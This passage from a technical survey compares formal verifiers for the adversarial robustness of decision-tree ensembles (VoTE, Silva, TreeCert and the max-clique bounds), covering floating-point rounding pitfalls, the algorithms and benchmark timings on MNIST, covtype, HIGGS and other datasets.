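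In the example at ε = 0.2, the first bound is +3.5, which is inconclusive. Tree A then splits the region at x1 = 0.4, the same split that settled the example for the method of Devos, Meert and Davis. Both resulting boxes pass with a bound of −0.5, so two boxes are enough, whereas enumeration needed six.

The order of the trees matters here. If VoTE split on tree C first, both pieces would remain inconclusive, with bounds of +2 and +3.5, and it would have to split each again on A. The 2019 paper allows any order and leaves finding the best one to future work.

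On the collision data, the slowest forest in the comparison, with 25 trees of depth 15, now took 2 seconds instead of 1,637. The slowest boosted model took 5 seconds instead of 576. For digits with the 5×5 window, a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 took 91 seconds instead of almost six hours. The speedup for boosted trees was smaller, with the largest model's time falling from 689 to 183 seconds.

The new version could also let all pixels change at once. The table gives the time for the whole test set at ε = 1; a dash means the researchers report no result.

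| Depth | Trees | Boosted: time | Boosted: verified accuracy | Forest: time | Forest: verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 70 s | 8.5% | 7 s | 13.6% |
| 5 | 50 | 316 s | 12.1% | 851 s | 14.2% |
| 5 | 75 | 13,239 s | 9.7% | – | – |
| 10 | 25 | 293 s | 16.1% | 12 s | 25.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 23,292 s | 16.0% | 7,636 s | 31.4% |
| 10 | 75 | – | – | – | – |

Verified accuracy is far lower here than in the window test. For the forest with 25 trees of depth 10, it drops from 74.8% to 25.7%, so the window test made that forest look almost three times as robust. Running times depend heavily on a few difficult inputs, so an average over a small sample of images could be badly off. In one of the slower experiments, a single image took 34% of the total time. VoTE's tree counts are not comparable with VeriGB's. Each VoTE tree holds a value for every class, so 50 trees means 50 in total,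 whereas VeriGB's digit models probably had 50 for each of the ten classes.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), by the same two researchers, presents the combined procedure as a recursive algorithm and studies its time and memory use. Memory grows only linearly with the number of trees, because a depth-first walk stores the branches waiting along the current path and discards each box after checking it. With 50 trees of depth 10, at most 500 boxes are waiting at once, however many the walk visits. Even if each stored all 784 pixel intervals as 32-bit numbers, they would fill only about 3 megabytes. The boxes also don't overlap, so several processors can work on them independently, and the paper includes runs on 32 cores. It also uses VoTE to check properties specific to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Silva, another exact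 verifier based on boxes, was generally faster than VoTE in the tests that Urban and Miné describe.

### The same numbers, in the same order

Computers round after each addition, so the score and any certificate based on it can depend on the order in which the program adds the trees' outputs. Suppose four trees output 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding them in this order gives about 10⁻¹⁶, but adding them in the order 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.6 gives exactly 0. If the model predicts the positive class only for scores above zero, the two orders give different predictions.

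Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore made VoRF copy the arithmetic of scikit-learn, the library they used to train their forests. VoRF uses 32-bit numbers, adds up the values from all the trees, and then divides by the number of trees. They point out that another library might use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's value before adding, and that the verifier would then have to do the same.

Enumeration handles rounding well because each leaf combination has one score, which the verifier can compute exactly as the deployed program does. VoTE's bounds are also safe if it adds the trees' outputs in the same order as the program. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so increasing the terms cannot make the rounded sum smaller. A version of VoTE that rearranged the trees to reach a verdict sooner would lose this guarantee.

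Rounding can cause larger errors at thresholds than in sums. In the example, an input with x1 = 0.400000001 is just above tree A's threshold of 0.4 in 64-bit arithmetic, so A gives −2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the input and the threshold round to the same number, so A gives +2. *Issues when switching to float*, a guide from ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models, warns that converting from 64 to 32 bits is usually harmless only when the prediction function is continuous, which a tree's is not.

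Libraries also differ in how they compare an input with a threshold. According to *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* (2022), scikit-learn rounds the input to 32 bits before the comparison, whereas ONNX compares two numbers of the same type. *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* (2022) describes a similar mismatch for the boosting library LightGBM, which stores its thresholds in 64 bits. A certificate for the original model may therefore not hold for the converted model, even if the conversion works as designed.

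Later research on this gap has concentrated on neural networks, but some of it carries over directly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number model and unsound for the deployed one. Their proof needs only a sum of constants, which is how a tree ensemble computes its score. They also built digit classifiers with a hidden component that detects the precision or the order of addition. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the verifiers they tested caught every such network. They conclude that bounds are reliable if the program always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

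When the order is unknown or varies between runs, a verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that the neural network verifier GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of five models once it accounted for rounding, even when the analysis itself ran in 64 bits.

The overhead should be lower for tree ensembles, because their score is a single sum. Standard error analysis bounds the error from adding K numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, by (K − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 trees with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, this bound is about 0.006. A verifier that required the score to exceed zero by this margin would account for every order of addition, but not for differences in thresholds. Another option is to change the deployed program. *Efficient and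 Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) considers an exact summation method that collects the terms in a fixed-point accumulator, which makes the order irrelevant.

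## Silva: abstract interpretation with boxes

VoTE's bound for a box is an example of abstract interpretation, a technique that software engineers have used since the 1970s to prove properties of programs without running them on every input. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) introduced Silva, an exact verifier based on the theory of abstract interpretation. In practice, Silva works much like the version of VoTE that computes bounds first and splits only where needed. But the theory shows which steps lose information, and therefore for which trees and perturbation regions the method is exact.

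### Running a classifier on a whole set of inputs

Abstract interpretation runs a program on a short description of a set of inputs, instead of on a single input, and obtains a description of a set that contains every possible output. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) illustrates this with descriptions that keep only the sign of a number. A positive number plus a positive number is positive, but a positive number plus a negative one may be positive, negative or zero, so the result is "unknown". Such an answer is called an over-approximation, because it is never wrong but can be vague. The family of descriptions (here, the signs) is called an abstract domain.

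Silva's abstract domain consists of boxes whose intervals may have open or closed ends. For each tree, Silva finds the leaves that a box overlaps and records the lowest and highest values these leaves give each class. Adding up the resulting intervals over all the trees (and dividing by the number of trees for a random forest) produces the abstract score, one interval per class.

Silva then drops every dominated class, meaning one whose highest score is below another class's lowest. In an example from Ranzato and Zanella, four classes have the score intervals [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third class scores at least 5, so it dominates the second and the fourth. The first class stays because it could score as high as 6. If only the original class is left, the prediction is the same everywhere in the box.

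If several classes are left, the prediction may still be robust, because the abstract score loses information in two ways. Adding the trees' intervals ignores whether a single input can reach all the chosen leaves, as in the tree-by-tree bound. Keeping a separate interval for each class also discards the relationship between the classes' scores. Suppose a tree gives two classes the scores 0.5 and 0.4 at one leaf, and 0.3 and 0.2 at another. The first class is always ahead by 0.1, but the intervals [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4] overlap, so neither class dominates.

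### Why boxes lose nothing at a threshold

The tests inside the trees cause no such loss, because a test of the form "feature at most k" cuts a box into exactly two smaller boxes. A test such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 would cut diagonally through the box where both features range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the smallest box around either half would be the whole box. Ranzato and Zanella suggest other abstract domains for trees with such tests, such as octagons for tests that add or subtract two features.

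All the loss comes from the scores, so Silva can remove it as VoTE does, by splitting the box until each piece reaches a single leaf in every tree. Ranzato and Zanella prove that this method is exact if the abstract domain represents both the tests and the perturbation region without error. The L-infinity ball is a box, so it meets the condition. A region that limits the total change across all features is not a box. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that boxes may over-approximate such regions, so a verifier could report a counterexample outside the real region.

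### The refinement algorithm

Silva starts with a single block, the perturbation region, and takes the trees one at a time. For each tree, it goes through all the current blocks:

1. It computes the block's abstract score and lists the classes that remain possible.
2. If the original class is not on the list, every input in the block is a counterexample. Silva stops and returns the whole block.
3. If the original class is the only one on the list, Silva certifies the block and leaves it as it is.
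4. Otherwise, Silva replaces the block with smaller ones, one for each leaf of the current tree that the block overlaps.

After each pass, Silva checks whether any class other than the original remains possible in any block. If none does, the prediction is robust.

Ranzato and Zanella's pseudocode needs two corrections. Step 4 adds each leaf's entire box, but it should add only the part inside the current block, because they require the blocks to partition the region. The pseudocode also ends after splitting along the last tree, without scoring the new pieces. A literal implementation could therefore reject a robust input when the classes' intervals overlap, as in the two-leaf example.

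For the three-tree example, let the positive class have the ensemble's score and the negative class a constant score of 0. At ε = 0.2, the positive class's score interval is [−6, 3.5], which contains 0, so the analysis cannot rule out either class. Splitting the region along tree A, as VoTE did, gives the score intervals [−2, −0.5] and [−6, −0.5]. Both are below 0, so one split is enough to prove robustness.

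At ε = 0.4, both features range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the same split gives the score intervals [−2, 1] and [−6, 1]. Tree B then cuts the second block at x1 = 0.6. The part below 0.6 is safe, with a score of at most −3, but the part above it and the first block are still undecided. Splitting the first block along tree C produces a block with x1 from 0.1 to 0.4 and x2 above 0.8, where every input has the score +1. Silva can return this block, and the user can pick any input in it as a counterexample.

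As in VoTE, the order of the blocks matters only for inputs that have a counterexample. Silva searches best-first, always taking the block that a heuristic rates most likely to contain a counterexample. Ranzato and Zanella define the heuristic only in the source code.

### Handwritten digits at one grey level

Ranzato and Zanella ran Silva on the 10,000 MNIST test images, letting every pixel change by one brightness level, with a time limit of one second per image. They measured stability, the share of images whose prediction cannot change under these changes to the pixels, whether or not it is correct. The table gives their results for random forests that average the trees' outputs and choose splits by entropy. These forests were more stable than averaging forests that choose splits by the Gini index, another common criterion. For 25 trees of depth 25, stability was 39.4% with entropy and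 31.8% with Gini, at almost the same accuracy.

| Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Stability | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 76.1% | 20.2% | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 0.8 s |
| 5 | 50 | 91.3% | 22.8% | 0.9 s |
| 25 | 5 | 85.6% | 19.7% | 6.9 s |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.4% | 28.8 s |
| 25 | 50 | 96.2% | 36.4% | 34.9 s |
| 50 | 5 | 85.4% | 24.2% | 811.9 s |
| 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 43.1 ± 1.5% | 874.1 s |
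| 50 | 50 | 96.6% | 41.3 ± 1.4% | 826.1 s |

The ± comes from images that hit the time limit. For the forest with 50 trees of depth 25, Silva certified 41.6% of the images and left another 3%, about 300 images, undecided. If all of those were stable, the true figure would be 44.6%. A limit of one second was enough for a fairly precise estimate here.

Increasing the depth from 5 to 25 made the forests more accurate and more stable. Going from 25 to 50 left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced stability, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. But with 50 trees, the two uncertainty intervals overlap, so the drop is not certain. Doubling the number of trees from 25 to 50 at depth 5 made verification more than a hundred times slower.

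They also broke the results down by whether the prediction was correct. For the forest with 25 trees of depth 25, 39.3% of the images had a correct and stable prediction, which is the verified accuracy. Another 56.8% had a correct but unstable prediction, meaning that some change of one brightness level could alter it. The prediction was wrong and unstable for 3.7% of the images and wrong but stable for only 0.1%, so this forest's stable predictions were nearly all correct.

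In one counterexample, a forest of 100 trees classified an image of a 7 correctly, but after the perturbation classes 2 and 7 had equal scores. Silva counts such a tie as a changed prediction.

### Silva and VoTE on the same digits

Ranzato and Zanella also compared Silva with VoTE, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the comparison a year later in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*. The table gives the total verification times from both studies.

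| Model (trees × depth) | Silva, 2020 | VoTE, 2020 | Silva, 2021 | VoTE, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 × 10 | 20 s | 11 s | 51 s | 21 s |
| Forest, 50 × 5 | 576 s | 833 s | 1,680 s | 1,234 s |
| Forest, 50 × 10 | 4,353 s | 7,704 s | 6,664 s | 4,101 s |
| Forest, 75 × 5 | 8,289 s | over 7 hours | 9,710 s | 7,860 s |
| Boosted, 75 × 10 | 6 s | 116 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| Boosted, 100 × 10 | 147 s | 974 s | 136 s | 83 s |
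| Boosted, 150 × 10 | 9,459 s | over 7 hours | 7,745 s | 6,795 s |

In the 2020 study, Silva was about 1.7 times faster than VoTE on the forest with 50 trees of depth 10 and 6.6 times faster on the boosted model with 100 trees. But the tools did not run on the same models or under the same time limits. On the two largest models, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image, while VoTE had only an overall limit of seven hours, so a few hard images could use up most of VoTE's time.

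In the 2021 study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used Silva's own models and gave both tools 60 seconds per image and one processor core. They wrote a converter between the two file formats and checked that converting a model back reproduced the original. Silva stores leaf values as integers and normalises them during the analysis, so they made VoTE do the same. Under these conditions, VoTE was faster on every model in the table, usually by a factor of less than two. It also left slightly fewer images undecided, for example 20 compared with Silva's 33 on the forest with 50 trees of depth 10. Each team found its own tool faster, and the first comparison therefore doesn't show that Silva's algorithm is faster.

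The difference in memory use was much larger. On the forest with 75 trees of depth 5, Silva used 51 gigabytes and VoTE used 68 megabytes. This is probably mostly because Silva's best-first search keeps far more waiting blocks in memory than VoTE's depth-first search.

In the 2020 study, the two tools' verified accuracies differed by up to 3.6 percentage points (17.8% for Silva and 14.2% for VoTE on the forest with 50 trees of depth 5), although two exact verifiers must agree on the same model. Ranzato and Zanella wrote that explaining this would require studying VoTE's source code. The tools were most likely run on different models. The study's forest figures for VoTE are identical to those that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had published for their own forests, while Silva's come from newly trained ones. Silva's figures are also higher than VoTE's at depth 5 but lower at depth 10. In the 2021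 study, whenever both tools reached a verdict on the same number of images, they also found the same number to be robust, which is good evidence that the errors in the printed pseudocode did not carry over into Silva itself.

The boosted models in these experiments had verified accuracies of 90% or more, compared with 16% to 30% for the forests. VoTE's earlier boosted model, with 50 trees of depth 10, reached only 16%, so boosting does not make models robust in general. The boosted models in these experiments came from the CatBoost library, which uses the same test at every node on a given level of a tree. A CatBoost tree of depth 10 has only ten distinct tests, whereas an ordinary tree of that depth can have 1,023. A change of one brightness level can therefore cross far fewer thresholds, which may explain the high robustness and short running times.

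### Is one grey level too easy?

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) left Silva and VoTE out of their experiments in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. They objected that these tools check robustness only for a distance of 1, "the easiest, most restrictive case", and do not estimate the distance to the closest counterexample. A small region touches few leaves, so good results at ε = 1 may be weak evidence of good results for larger perturbations.

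The limit is in the published experiments, not the algorithm. Silva accepts any ε, and the example command in its code repository, abstract-machine-learning's *Silva* (2019), uses a radius of 64. A binary search that calls Silva repeatedly would also find r*. Even ε = 1 was not trivial at the time, as VoTE's early tests with 5×5 windows in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) show.

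Silva has also handled a much larger ε. In *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) used it in Meta-Silvae, a training method that repeatedly recombines and mutates trees, favouring those with the best weighted sum of accuracy (90%) and stability (10%). Silva measures the stability. For a forest of 50 such trees at ε = 30, Silva determined whether each MNIST test image was stable, and 81.7% were. An ordinary forest with similar accuracy had a stability of 0%. These results do not show that Silva can handle a large ε on every model, because the first forest's training favoured stability, and for the second Silva only had to find counterexamples, which are plentiful at that distance.

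Independent tests on ordinary models support the objection more strongly. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues trained a forest of 101 trees of depth 6 to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and set ε to 0.015 of the brightness range, or just under four levels. Of about 4,200 test images, Silva left 434 undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with one minute, and 166 with either three or ten minutes. Restricting memory to 4 gigabytes raised the number undecided at ten minutes to 342.

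*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) reports the same trend for boosted models with a limit of ten seconds per input. On images of T-shirts and dresses, verified accuracy was 93 ± 1% at ε = 0.005, 81 ± 12% at 0.01 and 68 ± 21% at 0.015, so about 42% of the images were undecided at the largest ε. On the webspam data, it was 79 ± 18% at ε = 0.0008. In a separate timing test with 500 images per dataset, verification time depended heavily on the model. The clothing images took 3,448 seconds at ε = 0.015, while the digits 2 and 6 took three seconds at ε = 0.03. The paper does not clearly explain the result for the digits, except to say that hard problems can have easy cases.

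### Attackers written as programs

Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese describe the attacker as a program, because many realistic attacks cannot be described by a ball around the input. A loan applicant, for example, may be able to understate one figure more easily than another, and some changes may be possible only in certain circumstances. They translate a decision tree into nested if-statements, place the attacker's program in front of it, and apply abstract interpretation to the combination. Their tool, TreeCert, does this for attackers who follow rewriting rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the values for which the rule applies, the permitted change and a cost, and the attacker can apply rules in any order until a budget runs out.

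In their example, the attacker has a budget of 10 and two rules. Each use of the first lowers x1 by up to 1 and costs 5, and each use of the second raises x2 by up to 1 and costs 4. The tree predicts −1 if x2 ≤ 10 and x1 > 5, and +1 otherwise. For the input (6, 8), TreeCert introduces a counter for each rule and derives that 5 times the first counter plus 4 times the second is at most 10. Pushing x2 above 10 would take at least three uses of the second rule and cost 12, which exceeds the budget. Lowering x1 to 5 takes only one use of the first rule, so the attacker can reach (5, 8) and change the prediction to +1.

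A box would be too imprecise for this kind of attacker. Here it would include inputs where x1 falls to 4 and x2 rises to 10, although the attacker's budget allows only one of these changes. TreeCert instead uses polyhedra, an abstract domain that can express linear relations between variables, including the budget. Silva also needs a description of all possible attacks before it starts. This is easy to provide for a distance limit, but Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese argue that it is infeasible for arbitrary attackers. TreeCert derives the description from the attacker's program once and reuses it for every test input.

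They tested TreeCert on single decision trees for income, house prices and wine quality. In the income test, people could alter figures such as their capital gains, working hours or age. With the largest attack budget, the tree's error rate rose from 14% without an attack to 20% under the worst attack, and TreeCert's upper bound was 21%. In all three tests, the bound was at most two percentage points above the true worst-case error rate. TreeCert always finished within an hour, while an exact method that enumerates representative attacks took more than 12 hours on the income data with a budget of 100.

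TreeCert trades exactness for this flexibility, whereas Silva and VoTE are exact, as Urban and Miné note. It may report possible attacks that do not exist. It wrongly flagged up to 3% of the inputs that no attacker could push into an error. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese expected that extending it to ensembles would be straightforward to program, but left the extension's precision and speed to future work.

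## The max-clique formulation and its multi-level bounds

VoTE and Silva determine which leaves are compatible during the search, by splitting the perturbation region into ever smaller boxes. Chen and colleagues first record the compatibility of every pair of leaves in a graph, then search the graph for the combination with the highest score. A complete search can take exponential time, but the graph also gives a series of sound bounds, from the tree-by-tree bound to the exact answer. On large models, an intermediate bound takes seconds to compute, while the mixed-integer program can take minutes or hours.

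### A graph of compatible leaves

The graph has one node for every leaf whose box touches the perturbation region, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes intersect. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges run only between different trees and the graph is K-partite, with one part per tree.

In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, the region touches both leaves of A, both leaves of B and the lower two of C. Of the twelve pairs of leaves from different trees, eleven overlap. Only the edge between A's +2 leaf and B's +1 leaf is missing.

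A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair. It can contain at most one leaf from each tree, so no clique has more than K nodes, and a clique with exactly K nodes is a maximum clique. The leaves that x reaches always form such a clique. The example has six maximum cliques, because each of the three compatible pairs from A and B is compatible with either leaf of C. VoTE enumerates the same six combinations.

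Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a finite collection intersect, then all of them share a point. The max-clique formulation relies on this result because its edges record only whether two boxes overlap, whereas a feasible combination requires one input that lies in all K boxes. The result does not hold for all shapes. For example, the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three.

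To see why, first consider a single feature, where each box is an interval that excludes its left end and includes its right end. Let l be the largest left end and r the smallest right end. If l and r belong to the same interval, then l < r because the interval is not empty. If they belong to different intervals, then l < r because those two intervals overlap. Every interval begins at l or earlier and ends at r or later, so they all contain the stretch from l to r. With several features, two boxes intersect only if their intervals overlap in every feature, so the same argument applies to each feature. The common stretches form a box that lies inside every original box.

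The perturbation region is also a box, so the lemma applies to it. Its intervals include both endpoints, so their intersection with a leaf's intervals may be a single value. Every leaf in the graph intersects the region, and every two leaves in a clique intersect each other. The region and all K leaves of a maximum clique therefore share a point, which the adversary can choose as an input. Conversely, if an input in the region reaches K leaves, their boxes all contain that input, so the leaves form a clique. The maximum cliques are therefore exactly the leaf combinations that the adversary can reach.

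For a negative prediction, verification now means finding

$$v^* = \max_{C} \sum_{i \in C} v_i$$

over all maximum cliques C, where v_i is the value of leaf i. The prediction is robust if v* is negative. In the example, v* is −0.5.

### Few trees or few features

Suppose each tree has at most n leaves and the inputs have d features. Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes time

$$\min\{\,O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\,\}.$$

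The term n^K counts the ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The other term counts cells in the input space. The ensemble has at most Kn boxes, each with two endpoints per feature. These endpoints divide each feature into about 2Kn intervals and the input space into about (2Kn)^d cells. All inputs in a cell lie in the same boxes, so there cannot be more feasible combinations than cells.

The running time is polynomial in the number of leaves when the number of trees is fixed, and also polynomial in the number of trees when the number of features is fixed. This does not contradict the NP-completeness result of Kantchelian and colleagues, because the numbers of trees and features both grow in their hard cases. It also fits VoRF's results with six inputs, where the growth in combinations slowed with each added tree, as it does when a count grows like a power of K.

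A graph's boxicity is the smallest dimension in which boxes can represent it. Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan (2010), in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*, note that finding the largest clique takes polynomial time when the boxicity is bounded. Algorithms that exploit this usually have to find the boxes first, and even deciding whether two dimensions are enough is NP-hard. Tree ensembles don't need this step because their leaves already come with boxes.

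In practice, the formula helps mainly when there are very few trees. The breast-cancer model has four trees of depth 6 with at most 64 leaves each, so there are at most 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations, which a computer can check. For a diabetes model with 20 trees of depth 5 and eight features, n^K is about 10³⁰ and (2Kn)^d is about 10²⁵. The second term is smaller because the model has few features, but it is still too large to be useful. Both terms are worst-case limits, however, and the mixed-integer program solved the diabetes model in 0.06 seconds per input.

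### Three ways to bound the score

A negative upper bound on v* is enough to prove robustness, so a verifier does not need to compute v* itself. It can get such a bound by ignoring some of the missing edges.

Ignoring all of them gives the tree-by-tree bound, which is +3.5 in the example.

The next bound uses the edges between consecutive trees. Put the trees in a row and consider every path that picks one leaf from each and follows an edge at each step. Every maximum clique is such a path, so the path with the highest total gives an upper bound on v*. Dynamic programming finds this path without listing them all. For each leaf i of tree k, it stores the highest total d_i of any path that ends there:

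$$d_i = v_i + \max_{j} d_j,$$

where j runs over the leaves of tree k − 1 that share an edge with i. For the first tree, d_i is just the leaf's value.

In the order A, B, C, the two leaves of A have totals of +2 and −2. B's −3 leaf can follow either of them, so its best total is 2 − 3 = −1. B's +1 leaf can follow only A's −2 leaf, so its total is also −1. Adding C's best leaf gives a bound of −0.5, which certifies the prediction. But in the order A, C, B, the bound is +3.5. The best path goes from A's +2 leaf through C's +0.5 leaf to B's +1 leaf, because the leaves of A and B are never checked against each other in this order.

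The third bound merges trees in groups of T. Within each group, the algorithm lists all cliques with one leaf from each tree and replaces each clique with a pseudo-node. The pseudo-node's value is the sum of the leaf values, and its box is the intersection of the leaves' boxes. By the lemma, this intersection is a nonempty box, so the algorithm can treat the pseudo-nodes as leaves of a larger tree. It can then compute either of the earlier bounds on the new graph, or merge these larger trees in groups of T again. After L levels, each group contains up to T^L of the original trees.

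Merging A with B in the example produces three pseudo-nodes:

| Leaves | Interval of x1 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: +2, B: −3 | up to 0.4 | −1 |
| A: −2, B: −3 | above 0.4, to 0.6 | −5 |
| A: −2, B: +1 | above 0.6 | −1 |

The highest value is −1. Adding the highest reachable value from C, +0.5, gives −0.5, so one level of merging certifies the prediction.

Merging A with C first does not improve the bound. These trees test different features, so all four pairs of leaves are compatible, and the best pair has the value 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding B's maximum of +1 gives +3.5 again. Dynamic programming on this grouping would still give v*, because with only two parts left, every path is a clique. A second level of merging would also give v*, since it puts all three trees in one group.

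The bound is sound for any order of the trees and never gets worse with merging, but how much it improves depends on which trees share a group. The published algorithm groups the trees in their given order and does not look for pairs that conflict. VoTE depends less on the grouping because splitting the region at one of A's thresholds limits the leaves available in all the other trees. By contrast, merging A with C does not limit the leaves available in B unless the verifier also uses the edges between groups.

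If the bound is still positive after L levels, the method cannot determine whether a counterexample exists, and the binary search continues with a smaller ε.

### Speed and tightness on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues compared their method with the mixed-integer program and its continuous relaxation. They used boosted trees trained with XGBoost and computed the final bound by summing each group's maximum. The times below are averages per input and include all ten rounds of the binary search. The last two columns divide the average certified radius by the average r*, so 1.00 would be perfect. For the datasets with an asterisk, the exact program and the relaxation were so slow that the researchers ran them on 50 inputs instead of 500.

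| Dataset | Trees | Exact time | Relaxation time | Multi-level time | Speed-up over exact | Relaxation ÷ r* | Multi-level ÷ r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s | 0.001 s | 12 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| diabetes | 20 | 0.061 s | 0.026 s | 0.018 s | 3.4 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 4.64 s | 2.67 s | 0.101 s | 46 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| covtype* | 80 | 355 s | 154 s | 3.39 s | 105 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
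| webspam | 100 | 47.2 s | 39.7 s | 0.404 s | 117 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| MNIST* | 200 | 367 s | 332 s | 5.14 s | 71 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 200 | 1,150 s | 898 s | 11.8 s | 97 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| HIGGS* | 300 | 68 min | 50 min | 1.29 s | 3,163 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 23.0 s | 11.6 s | 0.585 s | 39 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The speed-up for ijcnn1 follows from the two times. The paper prints 4.6, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

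The relaxation took 43% to 90% of the exact program's time, and its lower bound was less than a third of the true distance on every dataset. The multi-level method was always faster than the relaxation, and its lower bound was 0.66 to 1.00 times the true distance. On models trained to resist perturbations, the range was 0.70 to 1.00.

The ratios in the starred rows are rough because they compare an average over 500 inputs with an average over 50, so MNIST's ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that the bound was exact for every image. For datasets with more than two classes, the method compares the correct class with one other class at a time. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that this reduction can give incorrect results if applied naively.

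Dynamic programming tightened the bounds a little but often took much longer. On HIGGS, it raised the average certified radius from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On ijcnn1, however, a single level of merging followed by dynamic programming proved 90% of r*, while the plain sum, with its own settings, proved 87% and took about twice as long.

In 2021, Devos and colleagues, who built the competing verifier Veritas, repeated the comparison on seven of the datasets. They trained new models with the same numbers and depths of trees, tuned the learning rates, used the original merging code, and averaged all methods over the same inputs. Merging did much worse than in 2019 on HIGGS, where it proved only 46% of r*, and on covtype, where it proved 57%. Its ratio also fell on MNIST, to 84%. On the other four datasets it did slightly or clearly better, with ratios from 69%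 on webspam to 92% on the digits 2 and 6. The bound's tightness evidently depends on the particular model as well as on its size.

The exact program was also much faster by then, thanks to a newer version of the Gurobi solver. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, it took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 23 seconds in the original study. Merging was still faster on all seven datasets, by factors between 3 (ijcnn1) and about 920 (HIGGS). However, the running times for merging were very uneven. On covtype they averaged 2.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 32 seconds, so a few inputs must have taken far longer than the rest.

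### Why the merging stalls

Chen and colleagues describe their method as anytime, since a user can stop after any level and keep the bound. On two models with 20 trees, they showed that the certified radius approaches r* as the number of levels or the size of the groups increases. One of the conference reviewers of Chen and colleagues asked how these two settings affect the running time. The answer matters a great deal for larger models, and Devos and colleagues measured it on ten covtype inputs, merging two groups at a time:

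| Levels | Original trees per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.43 s on average |
| 3 | 8 | 11 s on average |
| 4 | 16 | out of memory (8 GB) after 8.5 minutes in total |

Each level doubles the number of trees per group, which would square the number of pseudo-nodes per group if all leaves were compatible. With five reachable leaves per tree, a group of four trees has up to 625 pseudo-nodes, a group of eight up to 390,625, and a group of sixteen up to about 150 billion. Conflicts between leaves keep the actual counts lower, but VoRF's experiments on digits showed that trees that test different features rarely conflict. Merging also has to store all the pseudo-nodes of a level before it can build the next, whereas VoTE's depth-first walk discards each box after checking it.

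Devos and colleagues conclude that the method is anytime only in a limited sense. A model with 300 trees needs nine levels for an exact answer, but in practice the algorithm stalls after two or three. They also say that no setting on covtype would take between 0.43 and 11 seconds. That claim may be too strong, because the algorithm also allows groups of five, six or seven trees in a single level, and the run times for these would probably fall in that range. Even so, a user cannot set a time limit in advance and expect the best bound possible in that time.

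Their second criticism is that the merging is not guided towards the combinations that matter. The bound depends only on the highest value in each group, but the algorithm builds every pseudo-node, including ones with values too low to ever contribute to a positive score. It also does as much work on groups without conflicts, like A and C in the example, as on groups where merging lowers the bound.

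The third is that the method can prove robustness early but produces a concrete counterexample only if it runs to the end, because a positive bound may come from incompatible leaves until all the trees are in one group.

An earlier experiment by Devos and colleagues shows how rarely the merging finishes. They looked for the highest score an ensemble can reach inside a randomly chosen box, with a limit of 30 seconds or 4 gigabytes. On covtype, the merging finished for 42.5% of the problems with 25 trees, but only 8.1% with 200 trees. Depth mattered even more, with the share falling from 42.5% for trees of depth 3 to 0.8% for depth 8. On HIGGS and a dataset of insurance claims, it solved none of the problems with trees of depth 8. Many of these boxes were much larger than a typical robustness region, so the percentages would be higher for ordinary certificates.

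### Regions of other shapes

The lemma holds for any box-shaped region, so the graph can also be used to analyze single features. Chen and colleagues varied one pixel of a digit image, kept the others fixed, and computed how far it could move without changing the prediction. Many pixels could take any value without changing it. In a model trained in the standard way, some other pixels could each flip the prediction with a very small change.

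A reviewer suggested that ordinary feature-importance scores might identify the harmless pixels just as well as the robustness test, so the published version compares the two. An importance score summarises how much the splits on a pixel contributed during training. It is the same for every image and gives no guarantee. The scores were also above zero for more pixels than the robustness test found to matter.

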